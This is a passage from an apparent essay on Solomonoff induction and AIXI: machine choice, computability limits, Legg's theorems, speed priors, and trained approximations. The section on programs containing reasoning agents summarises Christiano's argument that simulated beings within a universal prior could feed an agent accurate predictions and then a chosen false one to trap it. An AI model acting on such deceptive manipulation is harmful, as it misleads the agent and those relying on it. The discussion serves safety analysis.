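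Sterkenburg adds that every predictor prefers simplicity in some sense. We can give short codes to the data a predictor considers likely, as in text compression, so that these data have short descriptions by definition. This also holds for a predictor that expects emeralds to turn blue. *Realism about the external world* also mentions that one can define the universal probabilities without Turing machines, as a reason to regard the machines as mere mathematical ingredients. If that is right, program length is also just a mathematical ingredient.

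A modest form of Ockham's razor holds in any language. Fewer than 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability above 1/1,000, so any prior over infinitely many hypotheses has to give a very low probability to nearly all of them, including most of those with long descriptions. But this is true on both $U$ and $V$, so it doesn't favour the straight rule over the bent one.

Sterkenburg's argument holds for reliability in the long run, but dominance doesn't determine how quickly a predictor learns. That depends on how much weight the predictor gives to the source of its data. A language that gives short descriptions to the regularities of our world would therefore speed up learning, though no theorem about universal machines provides one. The argument also affects the account of insight as high probability on short programs. If we can describe the same beliefs without reference to program length,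 the account rests on high probability, and shortness only reflects the language we chose.

### What the replies rescue

One reply is that the choice of machine is subjective and that this is an advantage. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff once found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary feature of his theory. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also defends the subjective interpretation of probability as the relevant one for universal induction. On this view, an agent's machine can encode its starting knowledge, just as a chemist's notation gives common molecules short names because chemists already know which ones are common.

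This keeps AIXI as an account of how a rational agent should use what it knows. But it gives up Hutter's goal of a "universal (parameterless) model" of the best agent, since the machine is now a very large parameter. It also makes Legg–Hutter intelligence relative to somebody's knowledge of the world. And a machine can encode superstition as easily as knowledge. An agent with a dogmatic prior is so sure a false threat is real that it never tests it, and nothing in its reasoning shows that the belief is false.

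Another reply relies on Hutter's theorem that, as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value on the history it actually sees. Even a dogmatic AIXI therefore learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. Its engineers could also correct it. If they made it depart from $\pi$ once and some reward followed, that would rule out $\nu$, and the agent would return to the ordinary mixture. On this view, refusing to explore may be sensible, since some untested dangers are real and an agent can learn about them more safely from a teacher.

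This saves the claim that AIXI understands what it observes, but not the claim that it understands its alternatives. AIXI can compute a prediction of what will happen after any action, which helped it in the barometer example. But for an action it never takes, the prediction may come from its universal machine and stay wrong forever. One corrective lesson also isn't enough in general, because under another prior AIXI could expect punishment only for departures after the engineers have left.

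The most ambitious reply is that some machines are more natural than others. If we could identify the natural ones, we could exclude $V$ and the dogmatic machines, and the theory would be objective again. Hutter called this the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to measure simplicity without choosing a language. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with machines that are easy to simulate coming up more often. If the visits settled into stable proportions, those proportions would show which machines are basic, but Müller proved that they never settle.

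A simpler idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. It also doesn't reliably exclude bad machines, because a dogmatic machine can run ordinary programs with a ten-bit translator. Bennett's preference for weak hypotheses still requires choosing a vocabulary, because a hypothesis's weakness depends on it.

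We could also require symmetry, so that every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, with high and low rewards swapped. A policy that acts at random would then score exactly 1/2. This would prevent the trick with AIXI's first action, because an equally weighted environment would reward that action and punish all others. Symmetry would also weaken a dogmatic prior, but not make it harmless. Departing from $\pi$ would become an even bet between reward 0 forever and reward 1 forever, with an expected reward of about 1/2. The agent that guessed only every third bit correctly would take the bet, but one that expected 0.6 from a mediocre policy would still refuse, even if a policy worth 0.9 was available.

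Sterkenburg doesn't rule out good arguments that one machine is the most natural. But he thinks they would have to go beyond the theory, which justifies all universal predictors equally by their reliability, and that they look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. Such a bias might be excellent. Python's bias toward the straight rule matches what most people would expect, and their expectations have been shaped by a world in which emeralds stay green. But such an argument relies on experience of this world, so while it can justify using $U$ here, it can't show that $U$ would be the right starting point for an agent that knew nothing.

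*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* looks for an objective answer in physics and proposes the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it, so nobody has to choose a programming language. This would decide between $U$ and $V$ if one of them needed a smaller device to run the same rule. But an agent could use the measure only if it knew, before its first observation, which devices the laws of nature allow.

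## Whether a universal learner can be both simple and computable

Even if everyone agreed on one universal machine, no program could compute the predictions that follow from it. Defenders of AIXI usually leave engineers to approximate those predictions as closely as their computers allow. But an argument from 1963 shows that every approximation is limited, and a later theorem ties that limit to how simple the approximation is.

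### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam directed the argument at Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg reduces the argument to two conditions on a universal method of prediction. The method should eventually learn every pattern that a program can produce, and a program should be able to carry it out. Putnam showed that no method meets both.

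Take any predictor that a program can compute. For every string of 0s and 1s it has seen, it gives a probability that the next symbol is 1. We can build a sequence against it as follows:

1. Run the predictor on the symbols so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Add the new symbol to the string and go back to step 1.

A program can follow these steps because the predictor is a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor always gives the actual next symbol a probability of at most 1/2. It does no better than a coin toss and never learns the sequence, no matter how much of it it sees.

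We can try this on Laplace's rule of succession, an old and simple predictor. After $n$ symbols, of which $k$ were 1s, it assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next symbol being a 1.

| Symbols so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol we write | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

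The result is 101010…, which has an obvious pattern. Over the first ten symbols, the rule has a log loss of 11.4 bits, compared with exactly 10 bits for assigning each symbol a probability of 1/2.

We could repair Laplace's rule by mixing it with the hypothesis "101010… forever" and giving each a probability of 1/2. The three steps then produce 01101010…. The opening 0 eliminates the new hypothesis, leaving Laplace's rule, which fails as before. Every repair produces another program, and for every program there is a sequence it fails to predict.

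### How Solomonoff and Levin widened the class

A mixture of all computable predictors would learn every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute that mixture. To form it, a program would need a list of all the programs that always return a prediction. But some programs run forever without returning anything, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that are merely slow.

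Solomonoff avoided this problem by also including programs that stop producing output, and Levin made this approach rigorous. Listing all programs is easy. The diagonal argument no longer works on this list because it requires outputting the opposite of a program's next symbol, and some programs never produce one. As a result, some hypotheses are no longer ordinary probability distributions. For example, a program may print 0101 and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next symbol can add up to less than 1.

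The universal prior $M$ belongs to this wider class. To estimate $M(x)$, we can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a program of $\ell$ bits finishes printing $x$. The estimate never decreases and approaches $M(x)$. So the class contains a member that dominates all the others, which Putnam had ruled out for computable predictors.

The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$, however, is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, which can rise or fall as the estimates of its two terms rise. If the current estimates are 0.008 and 0.010, the ratio is 0.8. If another program then finishes printing $x$ and adds 0.006 to the denominator, the ratio drops to 0.5. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can approach these predictions from below.

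Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that reuses Putnam's argument. Suppose a program could produce ever better lower bounds on the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1. We write 1s until a lower bound exceeds 1/2, then write a 0 and repeat. The bound must eventually exceed 1/2 each time, because the predictor learns every computable sequence, including any that continues with 1s forever. A program can follow these instructions, so the predictor must learn the resulting sequence too. But it gives 1 a probability above 1/2 each of the infinitely many times we write a 0, so no such program can exist.

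Solomonoff's predictions, like some reflective oracles, are still "limit computable", which means that a program's guesses eventually settle near the right value, although nobody can tell when. If we accept every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method and look for the best one, Putnam's original argument applies again, this time using an imaginary device that can tell whether a program will ever halt. The same argument applies at every higher level of uncomputability.

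Sterkenburg also considers how such a predictor would be used. Each prediction is due at some point, so something has to determine when to stop improving the guess. If a program does, the predictor and the stopping rule together form one computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program does, a machine can't follow the method. Putnam's argument also applies to approximations that get more computing time as the data grows, since the schedule for the extra time is part of the program.

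He adds that once we accept a predictor nobody can compute, we may as well use the plain mixture of computable predictors, which at least has ordinary probabilities. Leike and Hutter's work suggests a partial answer. If we remove from the universal prior the programs that stop producing output, then on some universal machines the result isn't even limit computable.

### How far AIXI is from computable

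Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, apply the diagonal argument to agents. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, we could write an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as that program does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first acts differently.

If a program could compute AIXI's policy, a computable environment could run that program and give no reward until AIXI departed from the policy, then the maximum reward forever after. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its policy. Because the environment is computable, it has some weight in AIXI's prior, say 0.001, and it never loses that weight because it predicts every reward correctly. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, departing from the policy is therefore always worth at least 0.001. Once AIXI expected less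 than that from following the policy, it would depart, and the program would have computed its action wrongly. This proof that no program can compute AIXI's policy works for every universal machine.

They then measured how far AIXI is from being computable, using imaginary halting oracles. A first-level oracle can determine whether any ordinary program halts, a second-level oracle can do so for programs that use a first-level one, and so on. Anything a program can compute with a first-level oracle is limit computable. The table gives the oracle level sufficient for each version of the agent.

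| Version of AIXI | To find the best action | To come within a small margin of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | second | first |
| Endless life, Hutter's definition | third | second |
| Endless life, revised definition | second | first |

Finding the exact best action takes a higher level because two actions may be equally good, and increasingly accurate estimates of two numbers never show that they are equal. An agent doesn't need to detect such ties, since it can take either action.

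Hutter's definition for an endless life requires another level because it counts rewards only in futures that never end. This also makes the agent behave oddly. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, one action earns a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other earns a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. Under Hutter's definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Under the revised definition, every reward counts, so the agent chooses the 1. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". The revised AIXI meets this requirement if its actions are allowed to fall slightly short of optimal.

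An agent that already knows its environment is far easier to compute. If that environment is computable and never ends, an ordinary program can find an action within any chosen margin of the best one. Its exhaustive search may take extremely long, but it finishes. AIXI is uncomputable because of its learning component, which its defenders equate with understanding.

### Legg's theorems

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks how complicated such a sequence has to be. He gives the predictor unlimited time and data, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it.

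Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. But the sequence we build against a predictor is never much more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it consists of the predictor and a few instructions for writing the opposite of each prediction. Suppose, for example, that the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50. The predictor will then predict every bit wrongly on a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits.

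It follows that a predictor $p$ which learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself be about that complex:

$$K(p) > n - c$$

Here $c$ is a constant that covers the instructions. With the numbers above, a predictor that learns everything up to 10,000 bits needs at least 9,950 bits.

Such predictors do exist, and Legg's construction shows why they need the bits. For $n = 20$, there are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and some number $h$ of them print symbols forever. The predictor has $h$ built in. Before each prediction, it runs all two million programs in parallel until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, then copies one that agrees with the data so far. Without $h$, it would have no rule for when to stop waiting for the others. Storing $h$ takes about 21 bits, or roughly $n$ bits in general. The predictor can't compute $h$ from the sequence it is predicting,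 since that sequence doesn't show which other programs will eventually stop printing.

Legg's other main theorem concerns statements of the form "predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$". A consistent system of axioms that can express these statements can't prove any of them once $n$ exceeds some value, even though infinitely many such predictors exist for every $n$.

To see why, imagine a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one for a given $n$, say a million, and then prints the predictor. Suppose the program takes 900 bits, plus about 30 to specify $n$. If the search succeeded, the program would describe the predictor in about 930 bits. But a predictor that learns everything up to a million bits can't have a description much shorter than a million bits, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable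 choices of axioms and machine. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The results extend to agents that learn from reward, because choosing good actions depends on predicting rewards.

By Legg's inequality, any program as short as AIXI's formula will fail on some pattern about as simple as the program itself, whatever computer it runs on. The inequality measures in bits how much is missing from AIXI's account of intelligence, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about human psychology. People who call the account too simple rarely give such a measure.

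The inequality applies only to programs, so it doesn't constrain AIXI, whose formula no program can compute. Legg contrasts his result with Solomonoff's "highly elegant but non-constructive theory", which can be both short and universal because it doesn't have to be computable. Hutter hoped that once AIXI was defined, the only difficulty left would be approximating it, as with minimax in chess. Legg's theorem shows that some of this difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing time, because an engineer would still have to choose between a short program that misses some simple patterns and a long one that misses fewer.

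This gives limited support to critics such as Negarestani and Deutsch. The bits that Legg's construction adds specify which programs go on forever. They don't supply concepts, explanations or knowledge of causes, and adding those to a program wouldn't by itself make it learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

The troublesome sequences are also extremely slow to produce. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all but a finite number of early symbols. A computer performing a trillion steps per second would need about 38,000 years to reach the eightieth symbol at that limit. So a simple, computable predictor can learn any pattern that we could realistically watch a machine produce.

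Legg's predictor can't be fast, because after seeing $n$ symbols it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps before it makes its next prediction. On a computer that performs a trillion steps per second, the prediction after 30 symbols would take about 53 days, and each later prediction would take four times as long as the one before it.

### What is lost when computation is limited

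Hutter designed a computable agent called AIXI*tl*, which does at least as well, in a sense he defines, as any program of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each of these programs outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Before its first cycle, AIXI*tl* searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward under the universal prior. In each cycle it runs all the programs it has kept and takes the action with the highest estimate.

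There may be as many as $2^l$ programs, and each runs for $t$ steps, so a cycle takes time proportional to

$$2^l \cdot t$$

A program of 100 bits is shorter than 13 characters of ordinary text. If every such program ran for a millionth of a second, and AIXI*tl* ran them one after another, it would choose an action about once every 40 million billion years. The search for proofs takes additional time proportional to $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, where $l_P$ is the maximum proof length considered and is usually much larger than $l$.

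AIXI*tl* also loses part of AIXI's optimality. It discards any program whose estimates cannot be proved in the space allowed, even if the program chooses excellent actions. Hutter thinks that good decisions and their justification usually go together, but he concedes that the justification may not be a provable estimate. AIXI*tl* also needs only a short program, whose length grows with the logarithms of $l$, $t$ and $l_P$, so it fails at every step on some pattern about as simple as itself.

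Encryption shows why a time limit matters. Anyone who can find the two prime factors of a public number can read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. "Find the factors, then decrypt" is a short program, so AIXI learns to read encrypted messages almost as easily as plain ones. An agent with limited time can know the program and still be unable to finish running it, just as people know how to calculate digits of π that nobody has reached.

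Another approach is to put running time into the prior. Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied it together with a variant of their own:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers the programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print it. As in Schmidhuber's measure for the chessboard problem, doubling a program's running time has the same effect as making the program one bit longer.

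If a 100-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols, a predictor using Solomonoff's prior never exceeds a total log loss of 100 bits on its output. With the speed prior, the limit is about 120 bits after a thousand symbols and 140 after a million, because the program has then run for about $2^{20}$ and $2^{40}$ steps. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the length. In general, a speed-prior predictor makes a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If a program needs $2^n$ steps for $n$ symbols, the limit rises by a full bit per symbol, which guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

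Speed priors are computable but slow. Filan and colleagues found that Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time, so a few more symbols can double the work. Their own version takes doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. But it has a guarantee for sources that involve chance, which nobody has proved for Schmidhuber's version.

They also proved, using Putnam's argument again, that no program can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. If a program could, the sequence built to defeat the predictor could also be computed in polynomial time. The predictor would then have to learn that sequence with few errors, yet it would get every symbol wrong. A predictor that learns every sequence in a class of this kind is always too hard to compute to belong to the class.

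### Programs that contain reasoning agents

AIXI's prior does not penalize programs for long running times. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that this could let simulated beings manipulate the prior's predictions. A short program can specify simple physical laws and run them until intelligent life evolves. The beings in this simulated universe might work out that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make decisions. If they controlled what their program printed, they could print correct predictions until a false one would serve their aims.

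The alternative to this program is one that describes our world directly. It has to specify our physical laws and also which of all the events in the universe are the agent's observations, and the second part could take many bits. The simulated beings could save some of those bits by working out which observations somebody might use for an important decision. Christiano argued that their program might therefore carry more weight than the direct description. If it were 20 bits shorter, it would have about a million times the weight.

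The longer program in the 0101 example also matched the data and then broke the pattern, but at an arbitrary point, whereas the simulated beings would choose the point. Solomonoff's error bound would still hold, since each false prediction eliminates the programs that made it. But a single false prediction may be enough to lead an agent that acts into a trap it can't leave.

A speed prior would make such programs much less probable, because it treats a simulation that runs for $2^{300}$ steps as 300 bits longer. It would also penalise a full simulation of our own universe, so most of the weight would go to quicker and rougher rules. Nobody can calculate these weights, and the argument relies on guesses about what simulated beings would want, so I treat it as a possibility, not a prediction about AIXI. The argument still exposes a gap in the account of insight as high probability on short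 programs. An agent could fit that account perfectly even if beings simulated within its hypotheses understood its situation better than it did and used that understanding against it.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders' standard replies are that predictors based on different machines converge as data come in, and that we can approximate the prior. Neth argues that defenders can't give both replies at once, because the approximations don't have to converge.

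Universal priors converge because they assign positive probability to the same events. By Putnam's argument, however, every computable predictor assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can exclude different sequences.

Suppose one predictor treats the data as fair coin tosses, and another gives half its weight to fair coin tosses and half to the hypothesis "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the second predictor gives "zeros forever" a probability of 1024/1025, while the first still gives it probability zero and gives the next digit a 1/2 chance of being 1. If the zeros continue, the two predictors move towards complete disagreement about whether a 1 will ever appear. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that when one predictor gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give positive probability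 to the two ending up in maximal disagreement despite seeing the same evidence.

Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on computation. That includes these two, crude as they may look. Until somebody says which approximations are good, the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor doesn't rule out any computable predictor.

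We could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences. They would then converge, but only because we had ruled out some computable patterns before seeing any data, which the universal prior was meant to make unnecessary. Choosing the right universal machine wouldn't be enough either, since two approximations that cut the same calculation short in different ways can also fail to converge.

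A defender might reply that an agent's real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and that the program only approximates them, much as a calculator approximates π. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such beliefs. But he doubts that a physical agent can, since everything it represents and does seems to depend on something computable. The comparison with π is also flawed, because a calculator's error has a known limit, whereas nobody can say how far a given approximation of a Solomonoff prediction is from the true value.

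I think defenders do better if they give up strict universality. Any two predictors that learn every sequence within Legg's limit of $2^n$ steps will eventually agree on all those sequences, whatever machines they are based on. This approach assumes only slightly more about the world than that it is computable, and Neth's argument gives no reason to think the assumption false. But it helps only if we can wait for the predictions, and Legg's own example takes 53 days to make one. Any predictor that answers in polynomial time fails on some sequence that can also be computed in polynomial time, so the patterns it misses include some that a computer could produce about as easily as it could run the predictor. For predictors of this kind, nothing guarantees that the effects of an arbitrary choice of language will ever disappear.

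## What approximations and trained networks show about the ideal

The best-known early approximation of AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011. It keeps AIXI's design but replaces the universal prior and the search through every possible future, which make AIXI impossible to run.

### A program that learned small games

Context-tree weighting (CTW) is a data compression method. *Language Modeling Is Compression* describes it as mixing the predictions of many Markov models, which predict the next symbol from only the last few. A context tree specifies how many past symbols to use, which can depend on the symbols themselves, for example one if the last symbol was 1 but three if it was 0. CTW averages over all trees up to some depth, giving smaller trees more weight. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it therefore mixes hypotheses and favours simple ones, but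 a shortcut in the arithmetic makes it fast enough to use.

In the 0101 example, a tree that looks back one symbol is enough. It estimates probabilities by counting, starting with half a count for each possible symbol. In 0101010101, a 1 is followed by a 0 four times and never by another 1, so after the final 1 this tree gives a 0 a probability of 4.5/5, or 90 per cent. But no tree of this kind can predict the binary digits of π any better than coin tosses, because the short program that prints them isn't among the hypotheses.

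The MC in MC-AIXI-CTW stands for Monte Carlo, which refers to methods that use random samples. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible answers in each cycle, an agent that looks ten cycles ahead has about $10^{18}$ futures to consider. MC-AIXI-CTW simulates a few thousand of them instead. The context trees generate the environment's answers, and the program samples the actions that have brought the most reward so far more often.

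The agent began without the rules of any game. It learned tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, all from its own play and the rewards. It also played a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only its surroundings. It learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating the pill that makes them vulnerable.

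One program could learn several unrelated games, which supports Hutter's claim that his framework is general. But context trees don't suit richer worlds. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 bits, so a tree would need about 10,000 levels to cover one whole picture, and the agent would almost never see the same context twice.

### Networks trained on random programs

Neural networks can cover a much wider range of patterns. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, trained networks to predict the output of random programs. The programs were in BrainPhoque, a tiny language whose seven instructions move along a memory tape, raise or lower a number, jump, or print. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. A training run used about 64 million of these outputs.

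Running random programs produces samples from the universal prior, apart from the limits on time and memory, so nobody has to calculate the prior itself. The network learns the prior's predictions because its training reduces log loss on those samples.

The 0101 example shows why. Suppose the training data came only from its two programs, in the proportion that their lengths imply. Of every 65 sequences that begin with 0101010101, 64 would continue with a 0 and one with a 1. A network that gives the 0 a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.20 bits on that symbol. With a probability of 64/65, the average loss is 0.11 bits, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the network towards the probability that Bayes' rule gives, although nobody has programmed the rule into it.

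In general, if $\xi$ is the mixture that produces the training data, the average log loss of a predictor $\rho$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

$H(\xi)$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor has, because the data are partly unpredictable. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$ is the excess loss, which is zero only if $\rho$ predicts exactly as $\xi$ does. A network that is large enough and trains successfully will therefore make the same predictions as the mixture. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence using only that sequence as input. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call this "amortized" Bayesian prediction, because the heavy computation of summing over hypotheses has already been done during training.

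Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore sampled instructions with unequal probabilities, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They also proved that the resulting prior is still universal. For almost any computable way of sampling programs that leaves none out, there is another universal machine on which plain coin flips would give the same prior.

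### How close the networks came

The clearest tests use data for which the exact Bayesian answer is known. Genewein and colleagues review several. LSTMs, which are networks with a built-in memory, learned to predict tosses of coins of unknown bias as well as the exact formula does, and their internal states matched the formula's running counts of heads and tails. In a harder test, the coin's bias changed at unannounced times, and the trained networks' total log loss over 256 tosses was within roughly 0.014 bits of the exact algorithm's. On data from random context trees, large LSTMs and transformers matched CTW, the exact solution for such data.

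These tests used sequences of the same length as those in training. When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the context-tree sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs became somewhat worse and the transformers failed. The transformers' predictions had matched those of CTW, a short algorithm that works at any length, for 256 symbols and then diverged, like the longer program in the 0101 example. A good match over the training range is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the simple rule behind its data.

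Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used the programs that had produced the test sequences to calculate an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. All their networks had a loss below this limit, without having seen the programs. However, the researchers describe the limit as loose, so the ideal predictor may do far better than the networks. The networks did worse on the output of longer programs, as expected from the theory.

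Grau-Moya and colleagues tested whether training on random programs helps networks with other tasks, an important question for a theory of general learning. On 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers trained on random programs showed a small increase in accuracy. The networks also did better than random guessing on context-tree data.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a chess experiment that bears on Hutter's comparison of AIXI with minimax. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million games in which Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine, had evaluated the positions. The network played well and solved difficult new puzzles without searching through future moves. Nearly all the positions were new, so it can't have been relying on memorized answers. But even with 270 million weights, it remained weaker than Stockfish, which does search. The experiment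 shows that a predictor can do much of a planner's work once a planner has supplied the training data.

### Small average errors and large errors in rare environments

A network's average loss says little about any single environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much damage a small average gap allows. Let $\eta$ be the predictor's excess log loss in bits, added up over a whole sequence and averaged over the sequences that the universal mixture produces. In an environment $\mu$, the predictor's total squared error then satisfies

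$$S(\mu, \rho) \le C\left(K(\mu) + \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}\right)$$

where $C$ depends only on the universal machine. The first term is the same size as Solomonoff's bound for the exact predictor, and the second comes from the approximation. With $\eta = 0.001$, a far smaller gap than in the test with the changing coin, and with constants set aside, the terms are:

| Complexity of the environment | Exact predictor | Added by the approximation |
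|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 | about 1 |
| 20 bits | 20 | about 1,000 |
| 30 bits | 30 | about 1,000,000 |

Li and Teng also proved that nobody can improve the second term by more than a constant factor. For any $\eta$, there are infinitely many environments in which some predictor within that gap errs this badly. In their construction, an environment might print one particular random-looking string of 30 bits and then zeros forever. About one sequence in $2^{30}$ begins with this string. The predictor matches the exact one except after that string, where it treats the next $N$ symbols as coin tosses.

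Each change adds at most one bit of loss, but only in the rare sequences that begin this way, so $N$ changes raise the average loss by at most $N/2^{30}$ bits. An allowed increase of 0.001 bits therefore permits about a million changes. In the environment that always begins with the string, the predictor then does no better than chance on a million consecutive zeros. Training would be unlikely to correct this, because if one sequence in $2^{30}$ had this opening, 64 million training sequences would have about a 6 per cent chance of including one.

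If we weight each environment by its prior probability, the approximation adds at most $0.69\,\eta$ to the squared error on average. An error of $\eta\,2^K$ in an environment with a weight of about $2^{-K}$ contributes only about $\eta$ to this average, though the bound rules out many such errors at once. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly on rare tasks.

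These theorems weaken the case for treating Solomonoff's predictor as a target. Its main advantage was that its total error grew only in proportion to $K$. A predictor can come extremely close to it on average and still lose that advantage in the environments where a learner would have to show that it is general.

Approximation also makes the choice of universal machine more important. Suppose the lengths of programs on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits. If we train a predictor on random programs for one machine and test it on random programs for the other, the bound on the extra error is about $c + 4^c\eta$. With $c = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the second term is about 1,000. For an exact predictor, $\eta = 0$ and the bound is about 10.

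Developers can protect performance on a family of environments by deliberately training on it. If they devote a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data to that family, the extra error on it is at most about $\log_2(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. With 1 per cent of the data and $\eta = 0.001$, this bound is about 7. This works only if they know in advance which families matter, and a universal learner was supposed not to need that knowledge.

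### Planning with an approximate predictor

An agent's own actions determine which predictions it needs. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends Li and Teng's analysis to agents that plan with a learned model. The model is trained on data from one policy, but the planner follows another. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the new policy makes any situation more common than it was in training. If the data-collecting agent pressed a button in one episode out of 100, and the planner always presses it, $\kappa$ is 100.

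The prediction error can then reach the order of

$$\kappa\, \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\kappa = 100$, the penalty for a 10-bit environment rises from about 1 to about 100. Suwandi proved that infinitely many computable environments allow a penalty of this size.

The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. If nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the rare environment from common ones, the model has practised the same situation in the common environments, so only $\kappa$ counts. The full penalty applies only when earlier observations have revealed the rare environment, because the model has then had almost no practice in similar situations.

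A planner chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to favour actions that its model overrates and can miss good actions that the model underrates. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action pays off half the time and another action pays off nine times in ten. The training data contain only the safe action, and the model gives the other one a 10 per cent chance. The agent therefore stays with the safe action and earns 0.4 less per choice on average than it could, although its predictions about that action are perfect. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem, but its false belief comes from the universal machine rather than from missing data.

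Suwandi also gives a more reassuring result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of a policy's value, averaged over the mixture, is off by at most

$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\,\eta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability of reaching a situation that the policy makes more than $c$ times as common as it was in training. With $c = 100$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the square root is about 0.19. To halve it, a developer has to cut $\eta$ to a quarter of its value. The result limits the average damage, but a planner can still fail badly in a particular environment.

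No single program can keep $\eta$ within a fixed limit as sequences grow. For any program, we can use Putnam's argument to build a sequence that has some weight in the universal mixture but on which the program loses at least one bit on every symbol. All these guarantees therefore apply to real predictors only up to some length.

### An agent that predicts rewards instead of the world

MC-AIXI-CTW, like AIXI, predicts how the environment will respond and then plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces an agent called AIQI that skips both steps. For each available action it predicts only the return, meaning the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. It works as follows:

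1. The agent looks back over its history and writes beside some of its past actions the return that followed.
2. A mixture predictor learns from this annotated history to predict the return of each action now available.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability it picks an action at random.

The agent can't annotate its latest actions with returns, because their rewards are still arriving. If a return covers five cycles, then at cycle 21 the agent uses the returns for cycles 1, 6, 11 and 16, the last of which covers cycles 16 to 20. It uses five predictors in rotation, so one is always up to date.

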